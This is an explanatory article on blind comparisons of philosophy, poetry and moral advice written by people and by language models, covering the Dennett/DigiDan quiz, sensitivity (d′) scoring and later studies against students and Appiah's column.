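# Blind comparisons of philosophy and poetry written by people and by AI

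## What a blind comparison asks and how it is scored

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The two best-known cases come from philosophy and poetry. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick his answer from among five, four of which a language model had written, and succeeded only about half the time. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, report that lay readers mistook poems by the chatbot ChatGPT for human work and rated them above those of famous poets.

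If readers cannot tell a machine's poem or philosophical answer from a person's, that alone does not show that the machine's work is as good or that the readers are poor judges. The interpretation depends largely on what the researchers asked the readers to do, how they obtained the machine's texts, how often a reader would be right by guessing, and who the readers were. Here, an expert is a judge with long training in the field or author concerned, and a lay reader is a judge without such training. Researchers usually recruit lay readers through a paid online panel.

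### Authorship, quality and resemblance

In an authorship task, the judge says who or what wrote a text, and the researcher counts the correct answers. In a rating task, the judge scores the text for beauty, for example, or for overall quality. A rating has no right answer, so the researcher can only compare the average score of the AI texts with that of the human texts.

Porter and Machery ran two experiments, which Davis (2024) summarises in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Readers in one judged whether ChatGPT or a human poet had written a poem, and readers in the other said how well they liked it. More precisely, the 696 readers in the rating task scored the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality, according to the press release at Nature Asia. A poem can do well on rhythm and badly on originality, so any claim that readers preferred the AI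 poems is a claim about their scores on particular qualities.

The result of the authorship task does not determine which texts readers will rate higher. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of weight-loss advice, readers took half of the machine's messages for human ones but rated the messages written by people slightly more helpful, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. Readers also took ChatGPT's poems for human work, but they rated those poems higher than the ones written by people.

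Ratings also reflect things that a critic might not count as quality. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared human and machine texts in ten pairs. Readers saw no difference in quality in six, preferred the machine's text in three and the person's in one. The human texts that lost were informal, with typing errors and unfinished sentences, which make a text worse for some purposes but not for others.

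People often confuse both tasks with judging whether a text resembles the work of a given author. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked about resemblance separately. After guessing which answer was Dennett's, their expert judges rated all five on a scale of how closely they resembled something he might say, from "not at all like" to "exactly like". A genuine answer can score low on this scale, because an author on an off day may write something unlike his usual work. A parody can score high even if it is bad, and a brilliant defence of a view that Dennett spent his career attacking should get the lowest rating.

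Schwitzgebel and colleagues treated authorship judgments as an indirect measure of quality. They reasoned that philosophical quality is hard to score, but Dennett was one of the world's best-known philosophers, so if experts struggle to tell a machine's answers from his, that gives some indication of how good the machine's answers are. This assumes that experts recognise Dennett's paragraphs by the things that make them good. They might instead rely on a tell, a feature that gives away the author but has no bearing on quality, such as a habit of punctuation. A machine could then pass by copying the habit without improving its philosophy, or be identified for lacking it however well it argued. To reduce this risk, the team gave the machine's answers uniform quotation marks and dashes before any judge saw them, though tells in the wording are harder to remove.

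### Where the machine's texts come from

The Dennett test used GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words to estimate which "token" is likely to come next in a text. A token is a sequence of characters that often occur together, on average about three quarters of a word. The program adds a likely token, then repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often it adds less likely tokens. Because of this variation, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

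A prompt is the text a user supplies, and prompting is the craft of choosing it well, since small changes to it can change the output a good deal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tried several long, detailed prompts before settling on a very short one. It was laid out like a printed interview, with the question followed by Dennett's name and a colon, so the text likely to come next was something Dennett might reply. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers in the poetry test asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of well-known authors.

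Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a chosen body of text, such as one author's works. It changes the model's numerical weights, whereas a prompt does not. The outputs reflect a compromise between the patterns of general text and those of the new material. DigiDan, the model in the Dennett test, was GPT-3 fine-tuned in 2022 on most of what Dennett had written. ChatGPT was not fine-tuned on Dickinson or Whitman for the poetry test, so the two experiments used rather different kinds of model.

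The result of a blind comparison also depends on whether someone selected the outputs. Suppose one output in ten is good. A reader who sees a single unselected output has a 10% chance of seeing a good one. If someone generates twenty and shows the reader the best, the chance rises to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though the machine has not improved. Researchers speak of a human in the loop when a person picks the machine's best outputs before readers see them (cherry-picking), and of a human out of the loop when nobody does. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues reviewed earlier demonstrations, they often could not establish how much cherry-picking had occurred. In their own test, they discarded answers that were too short, and two more for other reasons, but never chose an answer for its quality.

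When a person selects or edits the AI's writing before it is judged, the test measures what the person and the AI produce together. That may be what a publisher wants to know, but it is weak evidence about what the AI does alone.

### Chance rates and sensitivity

The chance rate is the share of correct answers expected from pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. How much skill a score reflects depends on this rate. Suppose one reader sees 100 pairs of poems, each with one poem by a poet and one by a machine, and picks out the poet's 50 times. Guessing would do as well, so this reader has shown no skill. A second reader sees 100 sets of five poems, each with one by a poet and four by a machine, and also picks out the poet's 50 times. Guessing would get about 20 right, and very rarely more than about 32, so the second reader has shown a good deal of skill.

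In a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, summarised by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, online participants judged whether stories, news articles and recipes came from people or from GPT-3. They were right 50% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. The Dennett experts also scored about 50%, but they chose among five options, so guessing would have produced only 20%.

To compare tests with different numbers of options, psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each text gives the judge an impression of how human it sounds, which can be represented by a number. The numbers for the machine's texts are assumed to follow a bell curve, and those for people's texts a second curve of equal width, centered higher on the scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the judge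 can only guess. At 1 they still overlap heavily, and at 3 they overlap little.

Now show the judge m texts of which exactly one is human, and let her pick the one that sounds most human. She is right if the human text's number, x, beats all the others. The probability density of x is φ(x − d′), where φ is the standard bell curve. The chance that any one machine text falls below x is Φ(x), the area under that curve to the left of x, and the chance that all m − 1 of them do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Summing over every possible x gives the expected share of correct answers:

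P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx, with x running from −∞ to +∞

If d′ is 0, this equals 1/m, the chance rate. With two options, the difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the formula simplifies to P = Φ(d′/√2).

In practice researchers know the share correct and want d′, so they have to run the formula backwards, which for more than two options takes a computer or a printed table. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, supply the table. A few of its values:

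| Share correct | d′ with two options | d′ with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.19 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 2.05 |

The second reader in the invented example, who was right half the time with five options, has a d′ of 1.02. With two options, the formula gives Φ(0.72), or about 0.76, so she would have been right about 76% of the time. The negative value in the table corresponds to a score below chance. A judge who reliably scores below chance has noticed a real difference between the texts but is interpreting it the wrong way round.

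Many tests show the texts one at a time. In the poetry test, each reader saw ten poems, five by one poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. The chance rate is again 50%, but readers may now lean towards one answer. Someone who calls every poem human will be right half the time without any skill. To correct for this, scorers count hits and false alarms separately. Knoblauch's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* gives the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F). If the judge is looking for machine texts, the hit rate H is the share of machine texts she calls machine-made, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of human texts she calls machine-made. The function z turns a share into the point on the bell curve with that much area to its left.

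For example, Schwitzgebel and colleagues quote a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which scientists caught 68% of the research abstracts that ChatGPT had written and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones. Those rates give d′ = 0.47 + 1.08, or about 1.55. There were only four judges, all co-authors of the study, so the result is more useful as an example of the calculation than as an estimate of how well scientists detect AI-written abstracts.

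Literary tests only partly meet the conditions behind these formulas. The formula for m options requires the impressions to be independent, as Knoblauch notes, but four answers from one model to the same question are likely to share habits. A judge who learns those habits can rule out all four at once, and her d′ from the table will then be higher than it would be on single texts. The two curves may also differ in width, since a group of human writers may well vary more than one model does. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, call equal variance a limiting assumption and offer software that doesn't require it, but few comparisons of poems or philosophy are published with enough detail to use it. It is best to treat d′ as a rough common scale and ignore the second decimal.

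### Why these are not Turing tests

Reports of such experiments often invoke the Turing test. Schwitzgebel and colleagues deny that their experiment was one, and the poetry test was not one either. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. For scoring, this is an authorship task with two options. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which corresponds to a d′ of at most 0.74.

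The interrogator, however, can ask questions. Turing imagines one asking the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as the "summer's day" in its first line. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing likens the exchange to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. The reader in a blind comparison can't question the author, and a line that came about by luck, or because someone picked it from twenty, looks the same on the page as a line whose author could defend every word.

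Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not run a proper Turing test, but they assumed that the experts would have reliably told Dennett from DigiDan in one, partly because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and kept no memory of earlier queries. They acknowledged that later models able to take in more text might do better.

A blind comparison of poetry requires a poem, which the Turing test does not, so it is more than an easier version of that test. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. That answer is acceptable in Turing's game, and a machine could win with it.

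## The test with Daniel Dennett's answers and a model trained on his writings

Before Dennett, Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside, and his collaborators Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Immanuel Kant and on Schwitzgebel's own blog. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett appealed to them partly because he was alive and could comment on the results. He had also spent much of his career on consciousness, on whether robots could have it, and on the faults of the Turing test. He gave his permission, and the team agreed not to publish any of the model's output without his consent. Only the team could question the model directly.

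### Building the model and the quiz

Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. This came to about three million tokens, or a little over two million words, and they trained the model on all of it four times (four "epochs"). They started with Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, as Schwitzgebel told a reader in the comments under *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the blog post in which he recruited participants. That is a lot of text for a single author, but it is only roughly one hundred-thousandth of the hundreds of billions of words on which GPT-3 was first trained.

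Dennett wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of ten questions on subjects such as God, free will, the self, and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. His answer on free will has only 40 words, and his answer on robots has 49. He knew what his answers would be used for. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), the post that announced the scores, P. D. Magnus wondered whether Dennett would have answered differently in an ordinary interview. Schwitzgebel replied that knowing the purpose might have influenced Dennett.

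The team then put the same ten questions to DigiDan in the form of a two-line interview. To stop readers from guessing by length, they cut each output at the first full stop after X − 5 words, where X was the number of words in Dennett's answer. For his 49-word answer about robots, they cut at the first full stop after word 44. They threw out any output that ended too early, and any that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which usually meant that the model had started generating the next turn of the interview. The first four outputs that passed for each question went into the quiz.

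Schwitzgebel estimated that about a third of the outputs were discarded, which would mean some 60 outputs for the 40 that readers saw. The counts in the paper imply a higher share. Nobody chose among the outputs by merit, but because of the length rule, the 40 are not quite a random sample of what DigiDan produced, and shorter outputs may be better or worse than longer ones.

The rule removed length as a clue to who wrote an answer, but it may have introduced another clue in how the answers end. Dennett chose where to end his, while DigiDan's were cut at whichever full stop came next, so they would end on a joke only by luck. Dennett's answers on robots and on free will both do, and one reader asked Schwitzgebel whether a person is more likely than a machine to finish on a punch line.

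The answers still differed in length on some questions. On free will, the machine answers run from 37 to 42 words and Dennett's is 40. On robots, the machine answers run from 57 to 77 words, and Dennett's is the shortest of the five at 49. That gap was partly due to a mistake. Three days after posting the results, Schwitzgebel reported that he had misapplied the length rule to three of the 40 outputs, including one in the robot question, where he had miscounted Dennett's words. He judged that leaving out the three affected questions would not materially change the outcome, and the published figures support this. The three were the hardest question and the second and third easiest, and no question had a success rate above 80%, so the experts' average on the other seven must be between about 47% and 55%, close to the 51% they scored on all ten.

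A model trained on four passes through the same books might simply repeat passages from them, in which case the experts would have been trying to distinguish Dennett's answers from his own earlier writing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues therefore ran the model's answers through Turnitin, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism, and searched for runs of words that the answers shared with the training texts. Neither check suggested that DigiDan was copying passages, but such checks detect repeated wording, not ideas restated in new words. Dennett himself told Vice that GPT-3 was "a sort of automatic plagiarist". At least one output clearly echoes an earlier period of his life. DigiDan's reply to a question about free will describes Dennett as still working on *Freedom Evolves*, a book published in 2003, and says it is due out next year.

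### How the three groups scored

The 98 lay readers came from the online panel Prolific and all had college degrees. Since most of them would not have known Dennett's work, the team told them only that "a well known philosopher" had written one of the five answers to each question and that a program trained on his works had generated the rest. Each reader saw five of the ten questions and earned a one-dollar bonus for getting at least three right. They averaged 1.20 right, compared with 1.00 expected from guessing. Over 490 answers, that gap is about twice the standard error, so the lay readers may have done slightly better than guessing.

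Dennett or Strasser nominated and contacted the 25 experts. Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right, but they averaged 5.08 out of ten. One expert got nine, nobody got ten, and most scored between three and eight. With only ten questions, luck alone moves a person's score by one or two either way, so the scores are weak evidence of which experts knew Dennett best.

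A third group, 302 people who followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog, averaged 4.81 out of ten. As a group they were not lay readers, since 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. They had also volunteered for the quiz and could take it at their own pace (one reader who scored nine said it had taken him over an hour). Their average differed from the experts' by about a quarter of a question, which is less than the uncertainty in the experts' average, so any knowledge the nominated experts had beyond that of a well-read philosopher gave them no measurable advantage.

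The lay readers' score is harder to compare with the other two. The experts could judge whether an answer sounded like Dennett, but the lay readers didn't know his writing and could only judge whether it sounded like a philosopher or a program. Their low score shows that the answers contained few general signs of machine authorship that educated readers unfamiliar with Dennett could use in 2022. It doesn't show how well they would have done after reading a few of his essays.

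On the five-point resemblance scale, the experts gave Dennett's own answers an average of 3.5, between "somewhat like" and "a lot like" him, and gave DigiDan's 2.3. These ratings probably reflect more than the guesses the experts had just made, although people tend to give a high mark to an answer they have picked. If the ratings had depended only on the guesses, the experts would have had to give the answers they picked an average of about 5.0, the top of the scale, and all the others about 1.9. More likely, many experts who picked a machine answer still thought Dennett's was a plausible second choice.

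A reader of the recruitment post pointed out a problem with the scale. The answer about *Freedom Evolves* cannot be Dennett's reply to a question from 2022, but it is exactly like something Dennett might say, since he probably did say it around 2002. A careful reader should therefore rule it out in the authorship task but give it the highest rating for resemblance. Schwitzgebel agreed that the scale didn't specify when Dennett might say it.

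### The scores on a common scale

Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, supply an approximation for converting these scores by hand to a test with two options, the more common design in this field. For five options, the expected share of correct answers is

P ≈ Φ((d′ − 1.022) / 1.226)

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. For the experts, P is 0.508. The point with that much area to its left is 0.02, so d′ is 1.022 + 1.226 × 0.02, or about 1.05. The two-option formula then gives Φ(0.74), or 0.77. An expert with this sensitivity who saw one answer by Dennett and one by DigiDan would pick Dennett's about 77% of the time. The same steps for the other groups give the rest of the table, and the d′ values agree with those that Hacker and Ratcliff list.

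| Judges | Average score | Share correct (five options) | d′ | Expected share with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 1.20 of 5 | 24% | 0.16 | 54–55% |
| Blog readers | 4.81 of 10 | 48% | 0.96 | 75% |
| Experts | 5.08 of 10 | 51% | 1.05 | 77% |
| Experts, as predicted | 8 of 10 | 80% | 2.05 | 93% |

The quiz only partly meets the conversion's assumptions. The four machine answers share one model's habits, which helps a judge more with five options than with two, so 77% may be too high. The conversion also applies a single d′ to every question, although the experts' success rates ranged from 20% to 80%. In the extreme case where every question was either as hard as the hardest or as easy as the easiest, the two-option figure would be about 72%.

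The bell curve is only one possible assumption. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, uses a different model, in which each option has a weight and the judge picks options in proportion to their weights. If each machine answer has a weight of 1 and Dennett's has a weight of λ, a judge choosing among five options is right with probability λ/(λ + 4). The experts' score of 0.508 then gives a λ of about 4.1, so they were about four times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any particular answer from DigiDan. With two options the probability is λ/(λ + 1), which is just over 80% for the experts and 56% for the lay readers. The choice of model therefore moves the experts' figure by three or four points, and the sample of 25 people adds an uncertainty of about the same size, so the estimate can't be more precise than "about three times in four".

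### Robots with beliefs

The experts did worst on a question about whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, what it would take, and whether human beings differ in some important way from a chess-playing machine, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction. Schwitzgebel published all five answers to it, with the number of experts who chose each.

| Answer, in summary | Source | Experts who chose it |
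|---|---|---|
| Some existing robots already have beliefs, for instance those of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT | DigiDan | 11 |
| What separates a chess computer from a person is not some special inner representation | DigiDan | 8 |
| Smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them; the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
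| It would be very difficult but not impossible | DigiDan | 1 |
| One should build a robot that has to work out what to do, and then does it | DigiDan | 0 |

Five out of 25 is exactly the chance rate, which gives a d′ of zero. But the experts were not guessing. If they had been, each answer would have received about five votes, and a split this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. Most of them shared firm views about which answers sounded like Dennett, but were wrong about which one he had written.

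Dennett's earlier work explains this. He was famous for the idea of the intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict its behaviour. A standard example is a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict if we assume that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to save her. Dennett's writings of the 1970s and 1980s seem generous in attributing beliefs to machines, so an expert who knew them had good reason to reject an answer on which smart machines have no beliefs at all. The winning machine answer also sounded like Dennett, down to the reference to Brooks, whose work he often mentioned.

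Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added another sentence to his answer, because he did think chess computers are agents of a very limited kind, with beliefs about where the pieces are. Three years later, in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel wrote that on one question DigiDan had arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett had. That description fits the chess question. An expert who picked the machine's answer there was wrong about who wrote it but may have chosen the best available account of what Dennett thought.

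The truncation error matters here too. The second most popular answer, with eight votes, was the one that Schwitzgebel had failed to cut after 50 words, as the rule required. The extra sentence, which treats the machine's inner representations as a kind of fiction, is arguably the most Dennettian part of the answer. Without it, some of the eight voters might have chosen differently, though nobody can tell whether they would have picked Dennett's answer or the one about Brooks.

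Magnus also complained that Dennett's genuine answer described what we had built so far, when the question asked whether we could build such a robot and what it would take. Schwitzgebel replied that people often sidestep the question in ordinary interviews too, so staying on the point may be a poor sign of a human author. He told another reader that not all the noise in the experiment came from GPT-3. If a philosopher can write a paragraph that specialists in his work would not expect from him, no judge can score 100% on this task, however well she knows his work, and the shortfall depends on the philosopher as well as the machine.

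### Free will, "Dave" and other tells

On free will, too, more experts chose a machine's answer than Dennett's. Dennett replied that the questioner had just shown that she has free will, since she can ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade her. He added that if she ever lost that freedom, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven of the 25 experts preferred a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Such distinctions are standard among compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do, and Dennett was one of the best known compatibilists. These experts had again chosen an answer that fitted his published position in a conventional way.

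Readers who discussed the quiz under Schwitzgebel's posts drew opposite conclusions from the same sentences. One who knew GPT-3's style thought the line about institutions was a typical "swerve" to a neighbouring topic. A second thought both of Dennett's closing jokes read like computer glitches, while a third recognised him by those jokes. Another, who had never heard of Dennett, got the robot question wrong but learned from it that he makes sudden comic leaps, and then found the free-will answer obvious. These few volunteers were recalling their reasoning, and some already knew the solution, so their comments can't establish how common each strategy was. They do show that an abrupt joke is a useful clue only to readers who know whether to expect one from this author.

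Other clues to Dennett's answers required no interest in philosophy. A reader who scored eight out of ten partly credited ruling out every answer that contained the phrase "I think". In the two questions that Schwitzgebel printed in full, three of the four machine answers about robots contain the phrase, as do three of the four about free will, and Dennett's answers do not. Ruling those out leaves two candidates for each question, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 50%. On free will, the other candidate is about the forthcoming *Freedom Evolves*, so a reader who knows when the book appeared can rule it out too and identify Dennett's answer without judging which is best.

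Some of the cues readers relied on were useless. One reader thought he had been clever to study the dashes, and he got six answers right. The team had made all the dashes uniform beforehand, so his correct answers must have come from something else or from luck.

The clearest tell was Dennett's use of "Dave" for David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness with whom he disagreed for decades, in his answer to a question about what he found interesting or valuable in Chalmers's work. This was the second easiest question for the experts, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledged that the nickname may have helped them. Dennett or Strasser had picked out the experts, so many of them probably moved in the same circles and would have known what he called his colleagues. At least one blog reader worked out during the test that the real Dennett uses first names for people he knows, while a program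 that has learned from books uses surnames. Another reader said that Chalmers himself took the blog version.

The team could have replaced "Dave" with "Chalmers" as mechanically as they had replaced the curly quotation marks. The success rate on this question would then have shown how well the experts could recognise Dennett's opinion of Chalmers. Instead, it also depends on whether they knew the nickname.

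### Recognition as a measure of quality

Schwitzgebel and colleagues wanted the experiment to bear on quality, and they made that aim more prominent after the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they ask whether language models can produce philosophical texts that are difficult to distinguish from texts by human philosophers. In the published version, they ask whether models can produce "expert-quality" texts. The experiment is the same in both, and no participant rated the answers for strength of reasoning, originality or clarity.

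The indirect measure does provide some evidence of quality. If DigiDan had mostly generated nonsense or beginners' mistakes, people who had spent years reading Dennett would have scored nearly perfectly. About half the time, an expert found at least one of four machine answers more credible as Dennett's than his own answer. DigiDan must therefore fairly often have produced a paragraph that a specialist could not immediately dismiss. In 2022, that was a surprising result for a program that predicts the next token, even to the people who ran the test.

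However, this result reflects only the most convincing of the four machine answers. An expert who erred chose the machine answer that seemed most like Dennett's, and the three weaker ones did not count against the machine. On average, only about 12% of the experts chose any given DigiDan answer, while 51% chose Dennett's. One reader suggested that if an expert had first picked out the best quarter of the outputs, the scores might have fallen nearly to chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that they would probably have fallen, but doubted they would have fallen that far.

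On individual questions, the experts' success at identifying Dennett's answer did not always reflect the quality of the answers. Schwitzgebel thought Dennett's answers on robots and free will were witty and tightly expressed and the machine's comparatively bland, yet the experts mostly did not pick Dennett's. On the Chalmers question they picked the right answer, perhaps because of a nickname. Counting correct guesses therefore makes DigiDan look better on robots and free will and worse on Chalmers, in each case for reasons unrelated to how good the philosophy was. The guesses may have reflected quality better on other questions, but without ratings of quality there is no way to find out how many.

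The closest thing to a direct verdict came from Dennett, who knew which answers were his. He told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that he would sign a few of the best without further ado. His comments are useful evidence of how much the answers varied in quality, since an average would hide the nonsense. But he was largely judging whether the answers were faithful to his views, and a philosopher may happily sign an undistinguished paragraph that correctly repeats what he has said many times. Schwitzgebel's impression was that Dennett was not at all struck by the novelty of the machine's answers.

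The comparison with a famous philosopher is least useful for judging novelty. Dennett's reputation rests on having thought of the intentional stance and developed it in response to objections over decades, while DigiDan learned from the finished work. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that it was unsurprising for a model fine-tuned on Dennett's writing to produce more text that sounds like Dennett. If an expert cannot tell the two apart, this may show that the imitation is competent, but it is no reason to credit the model with Dennett's ideas.

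The length of the answers also limits what can be inferred from the test. In 40 or 50 words a writer can state a position and perhaps add a joke, but can't raise a serious objection, answer it, and then show what follows for a different problem. Much of what separates good philosophy from plausible philosophy is in those steps. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, described to Vice how plausible text can hide a failure to understand. His group asked GPT-3 to explain why someone had sat in the front or the back of a car. The usual reason is social, since people sit in front beside a friend and in the back of a taxi. GPT-3 offered explanations such as the person's height. A single sentence like that can seem reasonable, and it takes a follow-up question or a longer text to discover that the program has missed the social reason.

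Readers can also supply coherence that a text lacks. Dennett thought this was the main lesson of the experiment. He told Vice that it showed how our involuntary efforts to make sense of anything "that looks roughly interpretable" can mislead us. An expert who reads a vague sentence about inner representations will tend to remember an argument from Dennett's books that would make sense of it, and her knowledge gives her more to fill in than other readers have. This may help explain why the nominated experts did hardly better than the blog readers, though the study offers no way to test it.

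Schwitzgebel and his colleagues made modest claims about their model. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," he said. Strasser stressed that some of such a program's output will be false and that the user doesn't know which part. Their evidence comes from 40 short outputs of one model, which 25 experts compared with ten paragraphs by Dennett. He was also an unusually favourable subject, since few philosophers have published three million tokens of text for a model to learn from.

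## Later comparisons of philosophical writing by people and by AI

After the Dennett test, most researchers turned to moral questions, which lay readers can judge without knowing any philosopher's work. They also asked readers directly which text was better, whereas Schwitzgebel and colleagues had inferred quality from mistaken guesses about authorship.

### Moral judgments by GPT-4 and by students

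In the moral Turing test that Allen and colleagues proposed, a judge tries to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so the researchers also proposed a comparative version in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared moral explanations by students and GPT-4. They took ten short descriptions of bad behaviour from earlier research by Aharoni. Half were moral offences, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In an introductory philosophy course, 68 undergraduates explained why each act was or was not wrong, and raters picked the best answers. The team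 gave GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answer to each, so any selection for quality favoured the students. The students' answers averaged 324 characters and GPT-4's averaged 405, or roughly 50 to 70 words. The team corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "in my opinion".

The judges were 286 American adults from Prolific. They first compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that an AI had written some of them. When the researchers then asked who had written the answers, only seven judges suggested an AI.

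For each quality, the researchers counted the pairs in which a reader preferred GPT-4's answer and subtracted those in which the reader preferred the student's. GPT-4's average lead was 3.0 pairs out of ten for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality and 1.2 for virtue, and it had no lead for compassion. A lead of three could mean that GPT-4 won six pairs, lost three and tied one. Readers preferred GPT-4's answers overall but often chose the student's.

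After readers had preferred the chatbot's answers, the researchers told them that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. The researchers had predicted that readers would do no better than chance, but the readers chose correctly about 71% of the time, with averages between 58% and 82% on individual pairs. That gives a d′ of about 0.78, compared with 1.05 for the Dennett experts.

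Aharoni and colleagues suggest that readers may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality. One of their own results is mild evidence against this. Readers preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention, so if quality had been the main clue, they should have identified GPT-4 more often on the moral offences. They identified it slightly less often there (70% against 73%). When asked how the texts differed, 70% of readers mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. They had also already read all twenty answers once, so they could have noticed that ten of them sounded alike.

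Quality and style are hard to separate even in a single pair of answers. On the gunpoint case, GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". The student wrote that the man had "robbed a hard-working person", although the description doesn't mention the victim's job or whether the gunman got any money. A reader might prefer GPT-4's answer because it keeps to the facts or because it sounds educated. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, favours the explanation based on style, as its title indicates.

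One way to test the role of style is to change the machine's wording. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) collected answers to 60 dilemmas from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. In one dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push someone off a footbridge. New readers saw the answers one at a time, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. Guessing about single texts is harder than choosing between two, so this 71% reflects a higher sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.1, if readers favored neither answer) than the 71% in the earlier study.

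The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's answers and add typing errors. Readers identified the author less accurately after these changes, though still better than chance. On dilemmas like the footbridge, their accuracy fell below 60%. Surface features had evidently helped them guess the author.

The results on agreement are less clear. On dilemmas like the footbridge, readers had agreed more with the machine's answers than with people's, and after the rewriting they showed no preference. This is only weak evidence that style had produced the preference, because the preference had been statistically significant only for the newer version, and the researchers rewrote the older version's answers. Both versions were also years out of date when the study appeared in August 2026.

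### Advice from a newspaper philosopher

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, sets a much higher standard for philosophical writing than students in an introductory course. He answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, his column in the New York Times Magazine.

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison with professional columnists. In both of its surveys, with 404 and 401 participants, a majority preferred ChatGPT's advice on every quality, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*. The second survey indicated that ChatGPT's longer, more detailed answers were only part of the reason.

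*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from Appiah with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 American participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that an AI had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The two did not differ significantly in nuance, which is perhaps the quality philosophers would value most of the five.

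Participants often recognised the AI's texts, so they too preferred writing they could identify as an AI's. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers titled their preprint "GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist", but the published title uses "rivals" and "perceived". The later wording fits the evidence better, because the ratings measure lay readers' impressions of the advice.

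In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average crowd worker's judgment is more reliable than Appiah's. Appiah may think hard before reaching an answer, and a quick reader may have trouble accepting it. This objection is a reason to doubt that the AI's advice was better moral reasoning just because lay readers preferred it, though it does not show that Appiah's advice was better.

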